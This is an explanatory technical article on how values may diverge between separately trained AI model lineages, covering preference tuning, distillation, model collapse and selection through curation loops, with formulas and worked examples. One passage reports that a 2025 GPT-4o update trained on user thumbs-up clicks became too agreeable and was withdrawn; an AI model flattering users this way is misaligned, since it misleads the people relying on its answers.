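# Value divergence between AI model lineages trained on separate data and feedback

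## What it means for two model lineages to diverge in values

Value divergence between AI model lineages is a growing difference, over successive generations, in how two families of language models judge moral, social and political questions. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting the next short word or piece of a word. The companies that build the leading models, mostly in the United States and China, use older models to write practice answers for newer ones, grade their attempts and filter their training text. Developers also tune their models on reactions from their own users and hired raters, and on data that a foreign competitor may be legally or practically unable to use. If the two lineages draw on separate models, feedback and data for long enough, their values might diverge too, which would complicate any standard of acceptable AI behaviour meant to apply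 in every country.

A *lineage* is a succession of models in which each new model draws on the weights (the billions of numbers that training adjusts), outputs or judgements of earlier ones. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for a chain in which each model produces the data that trains the next. According to the paper, such chains arise when developers generate synthetic text at scale, refine a model on its own outputs, or tune a raw model on data from a more polished model in the same family. Chains can also form unintentionally, because web pages collected for training contain more and more model-written text.

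An *ecosystem* is the setting in which developers build a lineage: the firms, their data sources, raters and users, and the rules they work under. One ecosystem can hold many lineages. A *value* is a model's stable tendency to judge or choose one way across many prompts. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) goes further and defines a model's values as the "latent and stable preference structure" behind its judgements. The behavioural definition is safer because nearly all the measurements are of behaviour.

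### How one model shapes the next

Training begins with pretraining, in which the model predicts the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. The resulting base model does little besides continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a Meta base model given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It supplies George W. Bush and then continues with the governor of Florida, plant breeders' rights and the calendar for 2009. Earlier models already influence this stage because the training text includes pages written by models. The ecosystem also influences it through the languages and sources available to the developer.

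Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model still predicts the next token, but it now trains on questions paired with good answers, and so learns to answer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's training answers as "written by humans or existing models". According to Lambert, models have largely taken over this job because a strong model now writes better answers than most people can supply in bulk. When that model is the developer's own previous flagship, its successor is trained to imitate how it handles delicate questions.

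Values enter most openly at the third stage, preference tuning. In the original recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict their choices. The reward model gives each answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). It rests on the Bradley–Terry assumption about how scores relate to choices:

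P(a rater prefers answer 1 to answer 2) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The developer then adjusts the main model to earn high scores, with a penalty for straying from a reference model, normally the fine-tuned model from the stage before. Lambert works through the derivation of the best possible solution, which is short enough to write out:

new(y | x) = old(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here old(y | x) is the probability that the reference model gives answer y, β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. The new model is the old one reweighted by the judge's scores, so the formula includes both inheritance and local feedback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old model has two possible answers to a question about euthanasia and gives them equally often, and that β is 1. If raters in one country score the permissive answer one point higher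 than the other, the model trained on their feedback gives it 73% of the time. If raters in another country score it one point lower, the model trained on theirs gives it 27% of the time.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same goal without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for r turns the score into β times the logarithm of new/old, plus a term that cancels whenever one compares two answers to the same prompt. The developer can therefore train directly on the raters' pairs by minimising

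−log σ( β·log[new(chosen)/old(chosen)] − β·log[new(rejected)/old(rejected)] )

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. In words, training widens the margin by which the new model, relative to the old one, favours the answer that the rater chose.

The values a model learns from feedback depend heavily on who the raters are. Lambert reports that professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, but it remains unclear who these workers are and whether they apply the developer's instructions or their own values. Some feedback also comes from users. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT, then withdrew it within days because the model had become too agreeable.

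The judge is increasingly another model because models are cheaper. Lambert estimates that in 2026 a human comparison costs a dollar or more and a model's costs less than a cent. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgements are noisy with little bias, while model judgements have little noise and more bias. This difference matters for a lineage because noise averages out over many comparisons and a consistent bias does not. In Constitutional AI, one version of this approach, the model criticises and revises its own answers against written principles, and the developer trains on the result. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) points out that this saves human labour but makes the final behaviour depend on the quality of the principles. Anthropic, the American company that has trained its Claude models with such methods since 2023, published a new constitution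 in January 2026. Claude uses it to produce conversations, answers and rankings of answers, all of which can be used to train future Claude models.

The last route is distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs or token probabilities of another (the teacher). The Chinese company Alibaba makes its smaller Qwen3 models this way, which the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) calls "Strong-to-Weak Distillation". DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, uses distillation to build its flagship. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains separate expert models for mathematics, coding, agent work and instruction following. It then trains a single student to match the experts' probabilities for each token of the student's own answers. Lambert notes that methods of this kind often require teacher and student to cut text into tokens in the same way, which favours teachers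 from the same model family. Imitating another firm's finished text doesn't require this, so that simpler form of distillation is easier to use between ecosystems.

### How researchers measure values

Most researchers infer a model's values by asking it questions that people have already answered. The World Values Survey has polled people in many countries since the 1980s on social, political, economic, religious and cultural matters (*Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, 2026). *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (2026) explains that the survey appeals to AI researchers because it lets them compare a model with the spread of human answers in each culture, rather than with a single measure of "human preferences" that blurs the cultures together. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses 19 of the 290 items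 in the survey's seventh wave. These items ask how justifiable actions such as divorce, euthanasia and terrorism are, from 1 (never) to 10 (always).

The same study also uses the Moral Foundations Questionnaire 2, which has 36 statements on six dimensions: care, equality, proportionality (reward according to merit), loyalty, authority and purity. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how well each statement describes them. One loyalty statement is "I think children should be taught to be loyal to their country".

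A set of 19 numerical answers can be pictured as an arrow in a space of 19 dimensions. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Haslett and colleagues prefer it because it captures relative importance, such as whether a respondent ranks equality above loyalty. Some respondents rate everything high, so the team first subtracts each respondent's average rating and divides by the spread of their ratings. The team also asks each model every question 20 times in each condition and averages the answers, since a model's answer can vary between runs.

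The subtraction makes sense for comparing models with people at one date, but it can hide changes over time. If a lineage became two points more permissive about all 19 actions, its adjusted scores would stay the same.

Zhang and colleagues build their profile from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten basic human values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. They mark each of 242 World Values Survey items as counting for, against or not at all towards each value. A model's score on a value is the sum of its answers to the items that count for it, minus the sum of its answers to those that count against it. The Euclidean (straight-line) distance between two models' ten-score profiles measures how far apart the models are. Because a model's answers shift with the framing of the question, the team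 poses every item in 625 different background situations and treats the model as a distribution of answers with a centre and a width. They compare distributions using the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the effort needed to reshape one into the other and reflects differences in both centre and width.

Rating statements on a scale differs from how people usually use these systems, so other researchers grade free text. The simplest method is to count keywords. To test whether a planted liking for owls passes down a chain of models, Vo and colleagues count how many answers mention owls. The count is easy to run and repeat, but a mention need not show a preference, so they had to check the counts against human and model raters. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) instead uses a jury of models to label each response by the moral foundation it appeals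 to, with human annotators as a check. A jury can take account of meaning, which a keyword count misses, but it also has leanings of its own, so a jury drawn from one ecosystem is poorly suited to comparing models from two.

None of these instruments is very reliable. A model can show one moral profile in English and another in Arabic, so *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) treats the questionnaire as a complementary diagnostic rather than as direct evidence of inner values. Refusals also limit the data. Haslett and colleagues had to exclude five models from one analysis because those models would not answer certain items, such as the one on abortion, in any of 20 attempts. Refusing to discuss abortion may well be a value, but it appears in the data only as a missing answer.

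### Difference and divergence

Let A(t) and B(t) be the value profiles of two lineages at generation t, and let D(t) be the distance between them on the researcher's chosen measure. The *difference* between the lineages is D(t) at a single generation. *Divergence* means that D(t) grows as t rises. The two are easy to confuse, and a table of invented numbers illustrates how much they can differ. Each figure is a lineage's average answer, from 1 to 10, on whether euthanasia is justifiable.

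| Case | Lineage A, generations 1–4 | Lineage B, generations 1–4 | D(t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large constant gap | 8.0, 8.0, 8.0, 8.0 | 3.0, 3.0, 3.0, 3.0 | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 |
| Small growing gap | 5.0, 5.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 5.2, 5.5, 5.9, 6.4 | 0.2, 0.5, 0.9, 1.4 |
| Parallel change | 4.0, 5.0, 6.0, 7.0 | 5.0, 6.0, 7.0, 8.0 | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.0 |

Only the second pair diverges, but someone who compared the models only once would worry about the first pair and ignore the second. In the third pair, each lineage moves three points, but the distance between them stays the same. A study that follows a single lineage and finds large changes therefore can't show whether two lineages have diverged. Measuring divergence requires testing both lineages on at least two dates, with the same questions in the same languages.

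Sampling noise will make D(t) slightly greater than zero even for two copies of the same model, so a rise is meaningful only if it exceeds that baseline. Lineages also produce new generations at different rates. A firm that trains a new generation every four months trains three in the time a yearly rival trains one, so a graph of D(t) by generation can look quite different from a graph by calendar date.

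### What can change the distance

Four things can move D(t), and each should leave a different trace.

Chance drift comes from sampling and training error, and it has no preferred direction. Each generation trains on a finite sample of its predecessor's output, in which some answers will be over-represented by luck. If each lineage takes independent random steps with variance s² on each of n value dimensions, the expected squared distance D(t)² is D(0)² + 2ns²t. Once the distance has outgrown the starting gap, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of generations, so doubling it takes about four times as long. Rerunning the chain from the same start would lead to different values. Two lineages in one country should drift apart about as fast as two on opposite sides of the Pacific. Repeated training on model output can also make rare content rarer, an effect known as model collapse,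 which would narrow the range of answers as well as shift their average. Mixing in reference data (data from outside the loop, usually written by people) at each generation works against both effects.

Selection occurs when developers keep the outputs that a judge prefers and train the next model on them. Unlike drift, selection has a direction, so reruns with the same judge should move the same way, and the gap between two ecosystems should grow fastest on the questions where their judges disagree. If each new model in the euthanasia example serves as the reference for the next round, with the same raters throughout, the share of permissive answers rises from 50% to 73%, 88% and 95% in one country and falls to 27%, 12% and 5% in the other. The gap grows more slowly each round as the shares approach 0% and 100%.

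An imposed difference is one that somebody introduces deliberately, through law, control of data or company policy. Examples include the Chinese government's requirement that domestic models embed socialist values, which Haslett and colleagues mention, and a company's constitution for its own model. D(t) should jump at the first generation after the rule takes effect, mainly on the topics the rule covers, and then stay flat until somebody changes the rule. A researcher with measurements from only two dates, one before the jump and one after, could easily mistake it for divergence.

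Contact is any passage of text, outputs or weights from one ecosystem into another. It normally shrinks D(t), and the sign to look for is a lineage that moves towards the other's profile soon after the other's models or text become available. Contact doesn't have to be heavy to matter. In a simple model, the other forces push the lineages apart by a fixed amount g each generation while contact closes a fraction c of the existing gap:

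D(t+1) = (1 − c) · D(t) + g

The gap then settles at g/c. If the push (g) is 0.2 points and contact closes a tenth of the gap (c = 0.1), the gap settles at 2 points. If contact closes only a fiftieth, the limit is 10 points, but a scale from 1 to 10 spans only 9, so in practice there is no limit.

### The argument for divergence

The case for expecting divergence is a chain of four premises and a conclusion.

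1. Each generation learns from its predecessors' output and from local feedback.
2. Values survive that passage.
3. Data and feedback push the ecosystems in different directions.
4. Little crosses the wall between them.

Therefore the gap between the ecosystems' values grows from generation to generation.

Premise 1 is the easiest to grant because developers describe the practice themselves, though it is unclear from their descriptions how much of a model's character comes from this route and how much from fresh human text. Premise 2 could fail without being noticed. A trait that loses half its strength at each step is almost gone after five or six steps unless something keeps restoring it. Societies plainly differ, but this doesn't guarantee premise 3, because raters spend much of their time judging whether an answer is correct, clear and polite, and a rater in Hangzhou and one in Ohio may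 want much the same thing on those points. Premise 4 depends on the size of g/c, since a modest leak is enough to limit the effect of a weak push.

The conclusion also does not follow from the four premises, because premise 3 does not require the push to continue. If two groups of raters differ by a fixed amount, selection moves each lineage to its own raters' preferences and then stops, leaving a large but constant difference. For the difference to keep growing, the preferences each lineage is selected for must move apart. That could happen if users' opinions shift towards those of the models they talk to every day, or if developers use models from their own lineage as judges, so that each generation's leanings set the standard for the next.

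## Chance drift when models learn from their predecessors' output

Two lineages could drift apart even if their developers, raters and users all wanted the same things, because each lineage picks up different errors as its models learn from older models' output. Researchers who study these errors mostly focus on model collapse, and usually measure how far a single chain of models strays from the human data it started with. Their results also apply to pairs of lineages. If two chains stray independently and in no preferred direction, the expected squared distance between them is the sum of their expected squared distances from the common start.

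### How copying errors build up

The best-known account of collapse, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024), attributes it to three kinds of error, chiefly sampling error. Suppose one text in a thousand defends some unpopular view, and the next model trains on a thousand texts. The chance that none of them contains the view is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or 37%. If that happens, the next model has no examples of the view to learn from, and neither do its successors.

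A common view will survive any single round, but its share still changes by chance. With no outside data, one view eventually replaces all the others, and in the simplest model the probability that a given view does so equals its original share. If 70% of the starting texts favour legal euthanasia and 30% oppose it, 70% of chains end up unanimously in favour and 30% unanimously against. Two independent chains that start from the same texts therefore end up on opposite sides with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 42%.

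Limits on what a model can express cause a different error. If people's opinions form two clusters and the model can only represent a single bell curve, it will put the peak between them, where perhaps nobody's opinion lies. On its own, this error arises in the first generation, because later models only have to copy a bell curve, which they can do well enough. Training error comes from the learning procedure and would remain even with unlimited data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) adds that developers can lose rare content through the settings they use to generate text. For instance, a low temperature makes likely words even likelier, so unusual phrasings and ideas disappear before the next model trains.

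These other errors are often systematic, so two developers who use similar architectures and settings will tend to make the same ones and shift their lineages in the same direction. Lineages that are otherwise alike diverge because of chance differences in sampling.

Shumailov and colleagues distinguish early collapse, when a model loses the rare parts of the distribution, from late collapse, when its output has little variety left and barely resembles the original data. To test for collapse in language models, they fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small Meta model with 125 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles. They had the model read each 64-token block of the articles and write the next 64 tokens. They trained the next model on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was as large as the original, and repeated the process for nine generations.

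Shumailov and colleagues measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better. It was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after training on the real articles. When later generations trained on synthetic text alone, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When each generation also received a random 10% of the original text, they found only minor degradation. In one example of collapse, a prompt about medieval church towers led the ninth-generation model to list jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

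The harsher version of this experiment discards all the human text after the first round, which developers have little reason to do. It also generates text by beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so trims rare content even if the model has learned it perfectly.

### Two lineages from one starting point

A simple calculation shows how far apart random sampling can move two lineages. Suppose both lineages' answers to some moral question start with the same normal distribution, with variance s². Each generation draws n answers from its predecessor and fits a new normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means using the sample's mean and variance.

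The new mean misses the old one by a random amount whose variance is the old variance divided by n. The new variance is on average (1 − 1/n) times the old one, because a sample is always a little less spread out around its own mean than around the true mean. The random steps therefore have expected variances of s²/n, then (s²/n)(1 − 1/n), then (s²/n)(1 − 1/n)², and so on. Adding up t of these steps and doubling the sum for two lineages gives:

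expected squared gap = 2s² · (1 − (1 − 1/n)^t)

With n = 100, the typical gap (the square root of the expected squared gap) is 0.31s after five generations and 0.89s after 50, when each lineage has lost on average 39% of its variance. In the long run the gap approaches 1.41s and the variance approaches zero, so each lineage gives a single answer, and the two answers are as far apart as two random draws from the original distribution. The lineages move apart as each loses variety, and the same formula describes how isolated animal populations lose genetic variety and grow apart by chance.

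However, the ceiling on the gap depends on how each generation estimates variance. The maximum-likelihood estimate divides by n. If each generation divides by n − 1 instead, the average variance no longer shrinks, and the expected squared gap is 2s²t/n, which grows without limit. Shumailov and colleagues use the n − 1 estimate in their theorem, in which the expected distance from the original data grows to infinity even though the variance in almost every chain shrinks to zero. A few chains with enormous variance keep the average variance from shrinking. It would therefore be unwise to draw conclusions about real models from the ceiling.

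Sample size matters much more. With a million samples per generation instead of 100, the typical gap after 50 generations is only 0.01s. Sampling luck should therefore be negligible on subjects that are common in the training data. For a rarely discussed subject, the relevant n is the number of texts about it, which could be small even in an enormous dataset. If chance drift affects the values of real models, it should appear first on obscure questions.

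### Adding human data

Now suppose that ten of the 100 samples in each generation come from the original human distribution, which both lineages share. The human data pull each mean back towards its starting point:

new mean = 0.9 · old mean + 0.1 · human mean + random error with variance s²/n

The gap stops growing once this pull balances the random errors. If the variance stays constant, the expected squared gap settles at 2s²/(n(1 − 0.9²)), or about 0.105s², which makes the typical gap 0.32s. The gap reaches most of this size within ten generations. Letting the variance change makes little difference, since each lineage keeps about 95% of its variance.

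Developers can also limit drift without new human data by keeping the old data. In the experiments where collapse is worst, each generation's output replaces the previous training set. In 2024, Gerstgrasser and colleagues studied what happens when synthetic text is instead added to the original human text and all earlier output. Later theoretical work confirms that this accumulation keeps the error bounded. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (Turgeman and Tirer, 2026) gives explicit limits for the normal distribution. If a chain starts with n human samples and never receives another, the expected squared error of its mean stays between s²/n and 2s²/n in every generation. Each new batch is a smaller share of the total data, so later errors hardly move the average.

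The table applies these results to two lineages with n = 100.

| What each generation trains on | Typical gap after 50 generations | Long-run gap | Long-run variance within each lineage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 outputs of its predecessor | 0.89s | 1.41s | none |
| 90 outputs of its predecessor and 10 samples of shared human data | 0.32s | 0.32s | about 95% of the original |
| The first 100 human samples and all output since | 0.14s to 0.20s | 0.14s to 0.20s | at least 98% of the original |

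Turgeman and Tirer's main result concerns developers who keep collecting new data but can't tell human text from synthetic text. In their model, any fixed share of fresh human data, however small, eventually removes the error. The share can even shrink towards zero if it does so slowly enough. A share that falls like 1/ln t is enough, but one that falls like 1/√t is not.

The error can take a very long time to shrink, though. If less than half of each new batch is synthetic, the error shrinks at the same rate as with purely human data, but above half, it shrinks more slowly. To halve the squared error, a developer needs 32 times as much data if 90% of each batch is synthetic, and about 10¹⁵ times as much if 99% is. In one setting that Turgeman and Tirer examine, the error at 90% synthetic data rises by 25% before it begins to fall.

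### The dispute over how much human data is enough

Researchers still disagree about how much human data it takes to prevent collapse. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) argues that small, fixed shares are not enough and that earlier work underestimated the amount needed. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that synthetic data can halt a model's improvement even if it makes up only 0.1% of the training set. Xie and Hu consider collapse practically irreversible once it has happened. In an experiment in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), the distribution did remain stable when 90% of each generation's data was fresh, but that is a large share. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that even the guarantees for accumulation require regularity conditions, which are technical assumptions about how well behaved the model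 is.

Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. Some researchers use the term when extra data no longer improves a model, while others reserve it for errors that grow from one generation to the next. Only growing errors can make two lineages keep drifting apart. Both groups accept that enough human data at each generation keeps these errors within bounds.

The human data needn't reach every model directly. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, study networks of models that train on one another's output. They define collapse as error that grows without limit relative to the error from the same amount of natural data. In their theory, a model avoids collapse if none of its sources, direct or indirect, is cut off from stable data such as human text, so even a model trained entirely on synthetic data can avoid it. But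 one source that is cut off can be enough to cause collapse. In one of their examples, three models train only on each other and collapse, and a fourth collapses because it learns from one of them, even though it also receives plenty of natural data.

By this test, two national ecosystems that each have their own supply of human text would both be safe from collapse. But Wu and colleagues assume that every model is being trained to learn the same population. Two countries' writers are different populations, so the human data have a different effect.

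### Human data from different populations

Return to the two lineages that take 10% human data in each generation, but suppose that each takes it from its own country. If the average answers in the two countries are m₁ and m₂, the expected difference between the lineages' means after t generations is:

(m₁ − m₂) · (1 − 0.9^t)

The lineages start out identical. The gap between them reaches half the difference between the two countries' populations in about seven generations and 90% of it in 22, with chance variation of roughly 0.32s on top. Reference data thus stop the lineages from drifting without limit, but they also pull them towards the existing difference between the populations. The gap levels off at that difference, though someone who measured only the first ten generations would see it grow every time and might expect it to keep growing.

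In actual text, however, some kinds of writing degrade less than others under repeated copying. Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, ran chains of 20 generations on posts from Twitter and Reddit and paragraphs from Wikipedia. Each generation started from a fresh base model, picked from four small ones by different developers, and trained on 4,000 texts from an accumulating pool, to which the team then added a mixture of new human and synthetic texts. On one set of tweets, quality and variety barely changed when a sixteenth of the added text was synthetic. The losses grew as the synthetic share rose, then levelled off once it reached about half.

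To find out which properties of the human text affect these losses, Kovač and colleagues divided four datasets into 800 clusters and ran two chains on each, one with an eighth of the data synthetic and the other with a quarter. Losses were greater for text with more varied wording and smaller for higher-quality text. They also tended to be smaller for text with a wider range of meanings. Two ecosystems could therefore follow the same training recipe and lose different amounts of variety simply because their people write differently.

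The changes also stayed largely within each type of text. When the team trained models on Twitter, Reddit and Wikipedia together, only three of the 21 statistically significant effects crossed from one source to another. Text in different languages might be similarly separate, so that a lineage could drift in Chinese without drifting in English. The experiments used only English text, so they didn't test this.

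The part of the study most relevant to values used tweets by United States senators. Kovač and colleagues prepared five datasets, ranging from entirely right-wing to entirely left-wing, and had a larger model score the output for political lean. Neutral tweets became more common over the generations and extreme ones rarer. Chains that started at either extreme moved towards the centre, those that started moderately left-wing moved further left, and those that started moderately right-wing crossed over to the left.

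The direction of change depended on the starting point in a regular way, so this is not chance drift. The pattern probably reflects leanings that the base models already had. Chains that began at opposite extremes also ended up closer together. The evidence is limited to American politics, models with one to two billion parameters and supervised fine-tuning, but it suggests that repeated training does not always push lineages apart, and may pull them together if they start from similar base models.

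### Filtering against local data

Developers usually filter a model's output before training on it, often by checking how closely it resembles real data. This filtering can undo the protection that accumulation provides. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies data silos, such as hospitals and banks that can't share their records. Each silo keeps the synthetic examples that best match its own data. When those data are narrow, the filter removes rare but valid examples as if they were mistakes.

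In their theoretical model, a developer generates candidates, keeps a fixed fraction around a target and adds them to everything collected so far. Accumulation would preserve most of the variance without the filter, but with it the mean moves to the target and the variance falls to zero, quickly at first and then roughly as a power of the number of generations. If two lineages have different targets, the gap between them settles at the distance between the targets. The difference is therefore limited, but each lineage stops producing any of the answers typical of the other.

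Qiao and colleagues tested this with an image generator that they first trained on 50,000 small photographs in ten categories. They then divided the photographs among ten parties, giving each a skewed selection. In each round they kept a quarter of the images they generated. After ten rounds they compared the results using the Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when generated images are closer to real ones, and recall, which is higher when generated images cover more of the variety in real ones.

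Choosing images at random gave a distance of 106 and a recall of 0.48. Choosing those nearest the centre of a party's own photographs did worse, with 116 and 0.35. The best method, with 71 and 0.58, scored images against summaries of all the parties' data, which the parties could compute without exchanging photographs. On a dataset of faces, however, choosing by a party's own photographs beat random choice, probably because even a skewed collection of faces shows what a face looks like.

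The silos in this study are short of data, unlike the American and Chinese ecosystems as a whole. The comparison fits better for subjects on which an ecosystem's own text is scarce or one-sided. On those subjects, a developer who filters for resemblance to local text could turn a modest difference in emphasis into the complete absence of a view.

### Does frontier training resemble a closed loop?

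Pretraining resembles the closed loops least. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to three billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. They compared ordinary web text with two kinds of synthetic text: web pages a model had rephrased and textbook chapters a model had written from scratch.

At larger data budgets, a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds web text reached the same accuracy five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rephrased text alone was no faster than web text. Textbook chapters alone did notably worse, in line with predictions of collapse, and so did a mixture containing two-thirds textbook chapters. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%. An earlier experiment with a much smaller model had suggested that even 1% synthetic data could cause collapse, but Kang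 and colleagues conclude that such findings don't extend to pretraining in general.

Their study covers only one round of training and measures how well models predict text, so it provides no direct evidence about values or later generations. It does suggest a practical reason for developers to keep most of their pretraining data human. If 70% of the data in the two-lineage example came from a shared human source, the gap would settle at 0.15s, barely more than the 0.14s that a single round of sampling creates. Rephrasing also ties each synthetic text to an existing page, whereas a freely written synthetic textbook has no such source. However, recent web pages include a growing amount of model output, so web text is less human than it used to be.

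Fine-tuning is closer to a closed loop because models now write most of the example answers, as Lambert reports. Fine-tuning datasets are also far smaller than pretraining datasets, and they more directly affect how a model handles moral questions. In the worst case in the table, a developer fine-tunes each generation on 100 new answers about euthanasia, all written by the previous model. Even so, the typical gap between two such lineages would be 0.31s after five generations. It would reach 0.89s after 50 generations, which would take almost 17 years at three generations a year.

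In real fine-tuning, developers also rank and revise the answers. This can correct a chance error before the next model learns it, or push a lineage much further than chance would, in the direction preferred by whoever ranks or revises the answers.

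## How feedback selects the values of the next generation

Selection happens through a curation loop. A model writes several candidate answers to each prompt, a judge keeps the best ones, and the next model trains on those. The judge can be a paid rater, a user, a reward model or an older model in the same lineage. Sometimes nobody plans the loop. The image generator Midjourney offers users four pictures for each prompt. The public dataset JourneyDB collects the pictures that users chose to enlarge, so anyone who trains a model on it is also training on those users' taste.

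### When the judge never changes

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024), Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues proved the main theorem about such loops. In their model, each generation draws K candidates at random and the judge picks one, choosing candidate x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where r(x) is the judge's score. With two candidates, this is the Bradley–Terry rule used in RLHF. The next generation exactly reproduces the distribution of picks.

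Let M(t) be the average of e^r over the answers of generation t, V(t) its variance, and r* the highest possible score. Then:

M(t+1) ≥ M(t) + ((K − 1) / K) · V(t) / e^(r*)

The average rises every round, and it is guaranteed to rise by more when the candidates differ more in score. Since the average cannot exceed e^(r*), the variance must shrink towards zero. In the long run, the model gives only answers that earn the top score.

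The theorem assumes that scores have an upper limit and that the first model has some chance of giving answers that score arbitrarily close to it. If the first model also has some chance of giving answers that reach the limit, the lineage converges to the first model's distribution restricted to those answers. Selection in this model therefore can't produce an answer that the first model had no chance of giving, and it preserves the original variety among answers that tie for the top score. The proof also assumes unlimited samples, a model that can copy any distribution, and a judge whose preferences don't change.

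As K grows, each round comes closer to multiplying every answer's probability by e^r and rescaling, which is the RLHF formula with β = 1. Ferbach and colleagues show that t such rounds have the same effect as one round of RLHF on the original model with β = 1/t. Ten generations of moderate selection therefore have the effect of one round with a tenth of the usual penalty for departing from the original model, even if no developer would have chosen a penalty that weak.

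### Two lineages with opposite judges

Suppose the two lineages in the earlier euthanasia example again start with 50% favourable answers, but their judges have slightly weaker preferences. One judge doubles the odds of a favourable answer each round and the other halves them. After four rounds, the odds in the first lineage have risen from 1:1 to 16:1, so 94% of its answers are favourable, compared with 6% in the other. If the judges saw only two candidates at a time instead of a large number, the same preferences would take the lineages to 80% and 20%, because many pairs would contain two answers of the same kind and the judge's preference would have no effect on them.

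Now let part of each round's training data come from a shared reference set in which 50% of answers are favourable. If the reference share is a, the first lineage's favourable share p changes as follows:

new p = a · 0.5 + (1 − a) · 2p / (1 + p)

| Reference share of each round's data | After four rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94% and 6% | 100% and 0% |
| 10% | 86% and 14% | 91% and 9% |
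| 50% | 64% and 36% | 64% and 36% |
| 90% | 52% and 48% | 52% and 48% |

A 10% share of human data controlled most of the chance drift in the earlier example, but it does little to counter a judge that consistently favors certain values.

Ferbach and colleagues prove two general results for mixed data. The average reward stays above that of the reference data, so selection still has some effect. The model also stays within a fixed distance of the reference data if the reference share is greater than (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of candidates. This threshold is one-half for two candidates and three-quarters for four.

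### Changing a value by selecting for something else

Judges can also change a value they don't care about. Ferbach and colleagues demonstrated this with an image generator they had trained on small photographs in ten categories. In each round, the generator produced 50,000 images and a simulated judge kept 2,500. When the judge favoured aeroplanes, the output collapsed to aeroplanes within ten rounds, as the theorem predicts.

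In a second test, the judge favoured any image that an automatic classifier could label confidently, whatever its category. The categories still became steadily more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some than others. When two-thirds of the training data were real photographs, the categories stayed roughly equal while the average score rose and then levelled off.

The same could happen with raters who judge only whether an answer is clear and polite. If the clearest answers in one language happen to be slightly more permissive, the raters' choices will make the model more permissive too.

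Animal breeders have long had an equation for such effects:

R = h² · S

Here S, the selection differential, is the trait's average among the animals the breeder keeps minus its average in the whole herd. The heritability h² is the fraction of this advantage that passes to the offspring, and R is the resulting change in the trait's average in the next generation.

In 2026, a researcher applied this idea to two small language models, Qwen3-4B and OLMo-3-7B, which were first fine-tuned to have an unusual trait, either a taste for risky gambles or a tendency to write insecure code. In each round, the model wrote six answers to every prompt. A judge compared each with an alternative answer and kept the two it preferred, and the model trained on those. The researcher then measured the trait on separate prompts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

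The product of two measurements, the candidates' *spread* and the judge's *agreement* with the trait, predicted the selection differential. Spread is the standard deviation of the candidates' trait scores, and agreement is the correlation between the judge's preferences and those scores. Over 367 rounds, the product explained 80% of the variation in the actual differentials (R² = 0.80). It needs no extra multiplier, probably because the best two of six normally distributed scores average 0.95 standard deviations above the mean, which is close to one.

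The simplest forecast of the next generation's trait was the average of the answers the judge had kept, which assumes a heritability of one. This forecast was off by 0.081 on average, compared with 0.128 for a forecast of no change. Forecasts of a run's final value from first-round measurements were off by 0.118, compared with 0.431 for no change. Most of the change happened in the early rounds.

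With these two quantities, one can estimate the effect of an indifferent judge. If the candidates' permissiveness has a spread of 0.3 and a correlation of 0.2 with the judge's clarity scores, permissiveness rises by about 0.06 in the first round, or six points on a 100-point scale.

The experiment covered only two traits, short loops and the simplest kind of training. Its largest source of error was that the judge's agreement changed as the candidates changed. As a result, in one set of runs that differed only in their random seed, the trait rose in some runs and fell in others. Selection can evidently amplify chance differences, so different outcomes across reruns of a lineage don't show that chance drift alone was responsible.

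### Judges who disagree with one another

Real ecosystems contain millions of users with different opinions. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) adds random variation in taste to the loop. Without reference data, the lineage still converges to the top-scoring answers, but an answer's score is now the average of e^r over the variation in taste. Disagreement among users therefore does not by itself preserve minority views.

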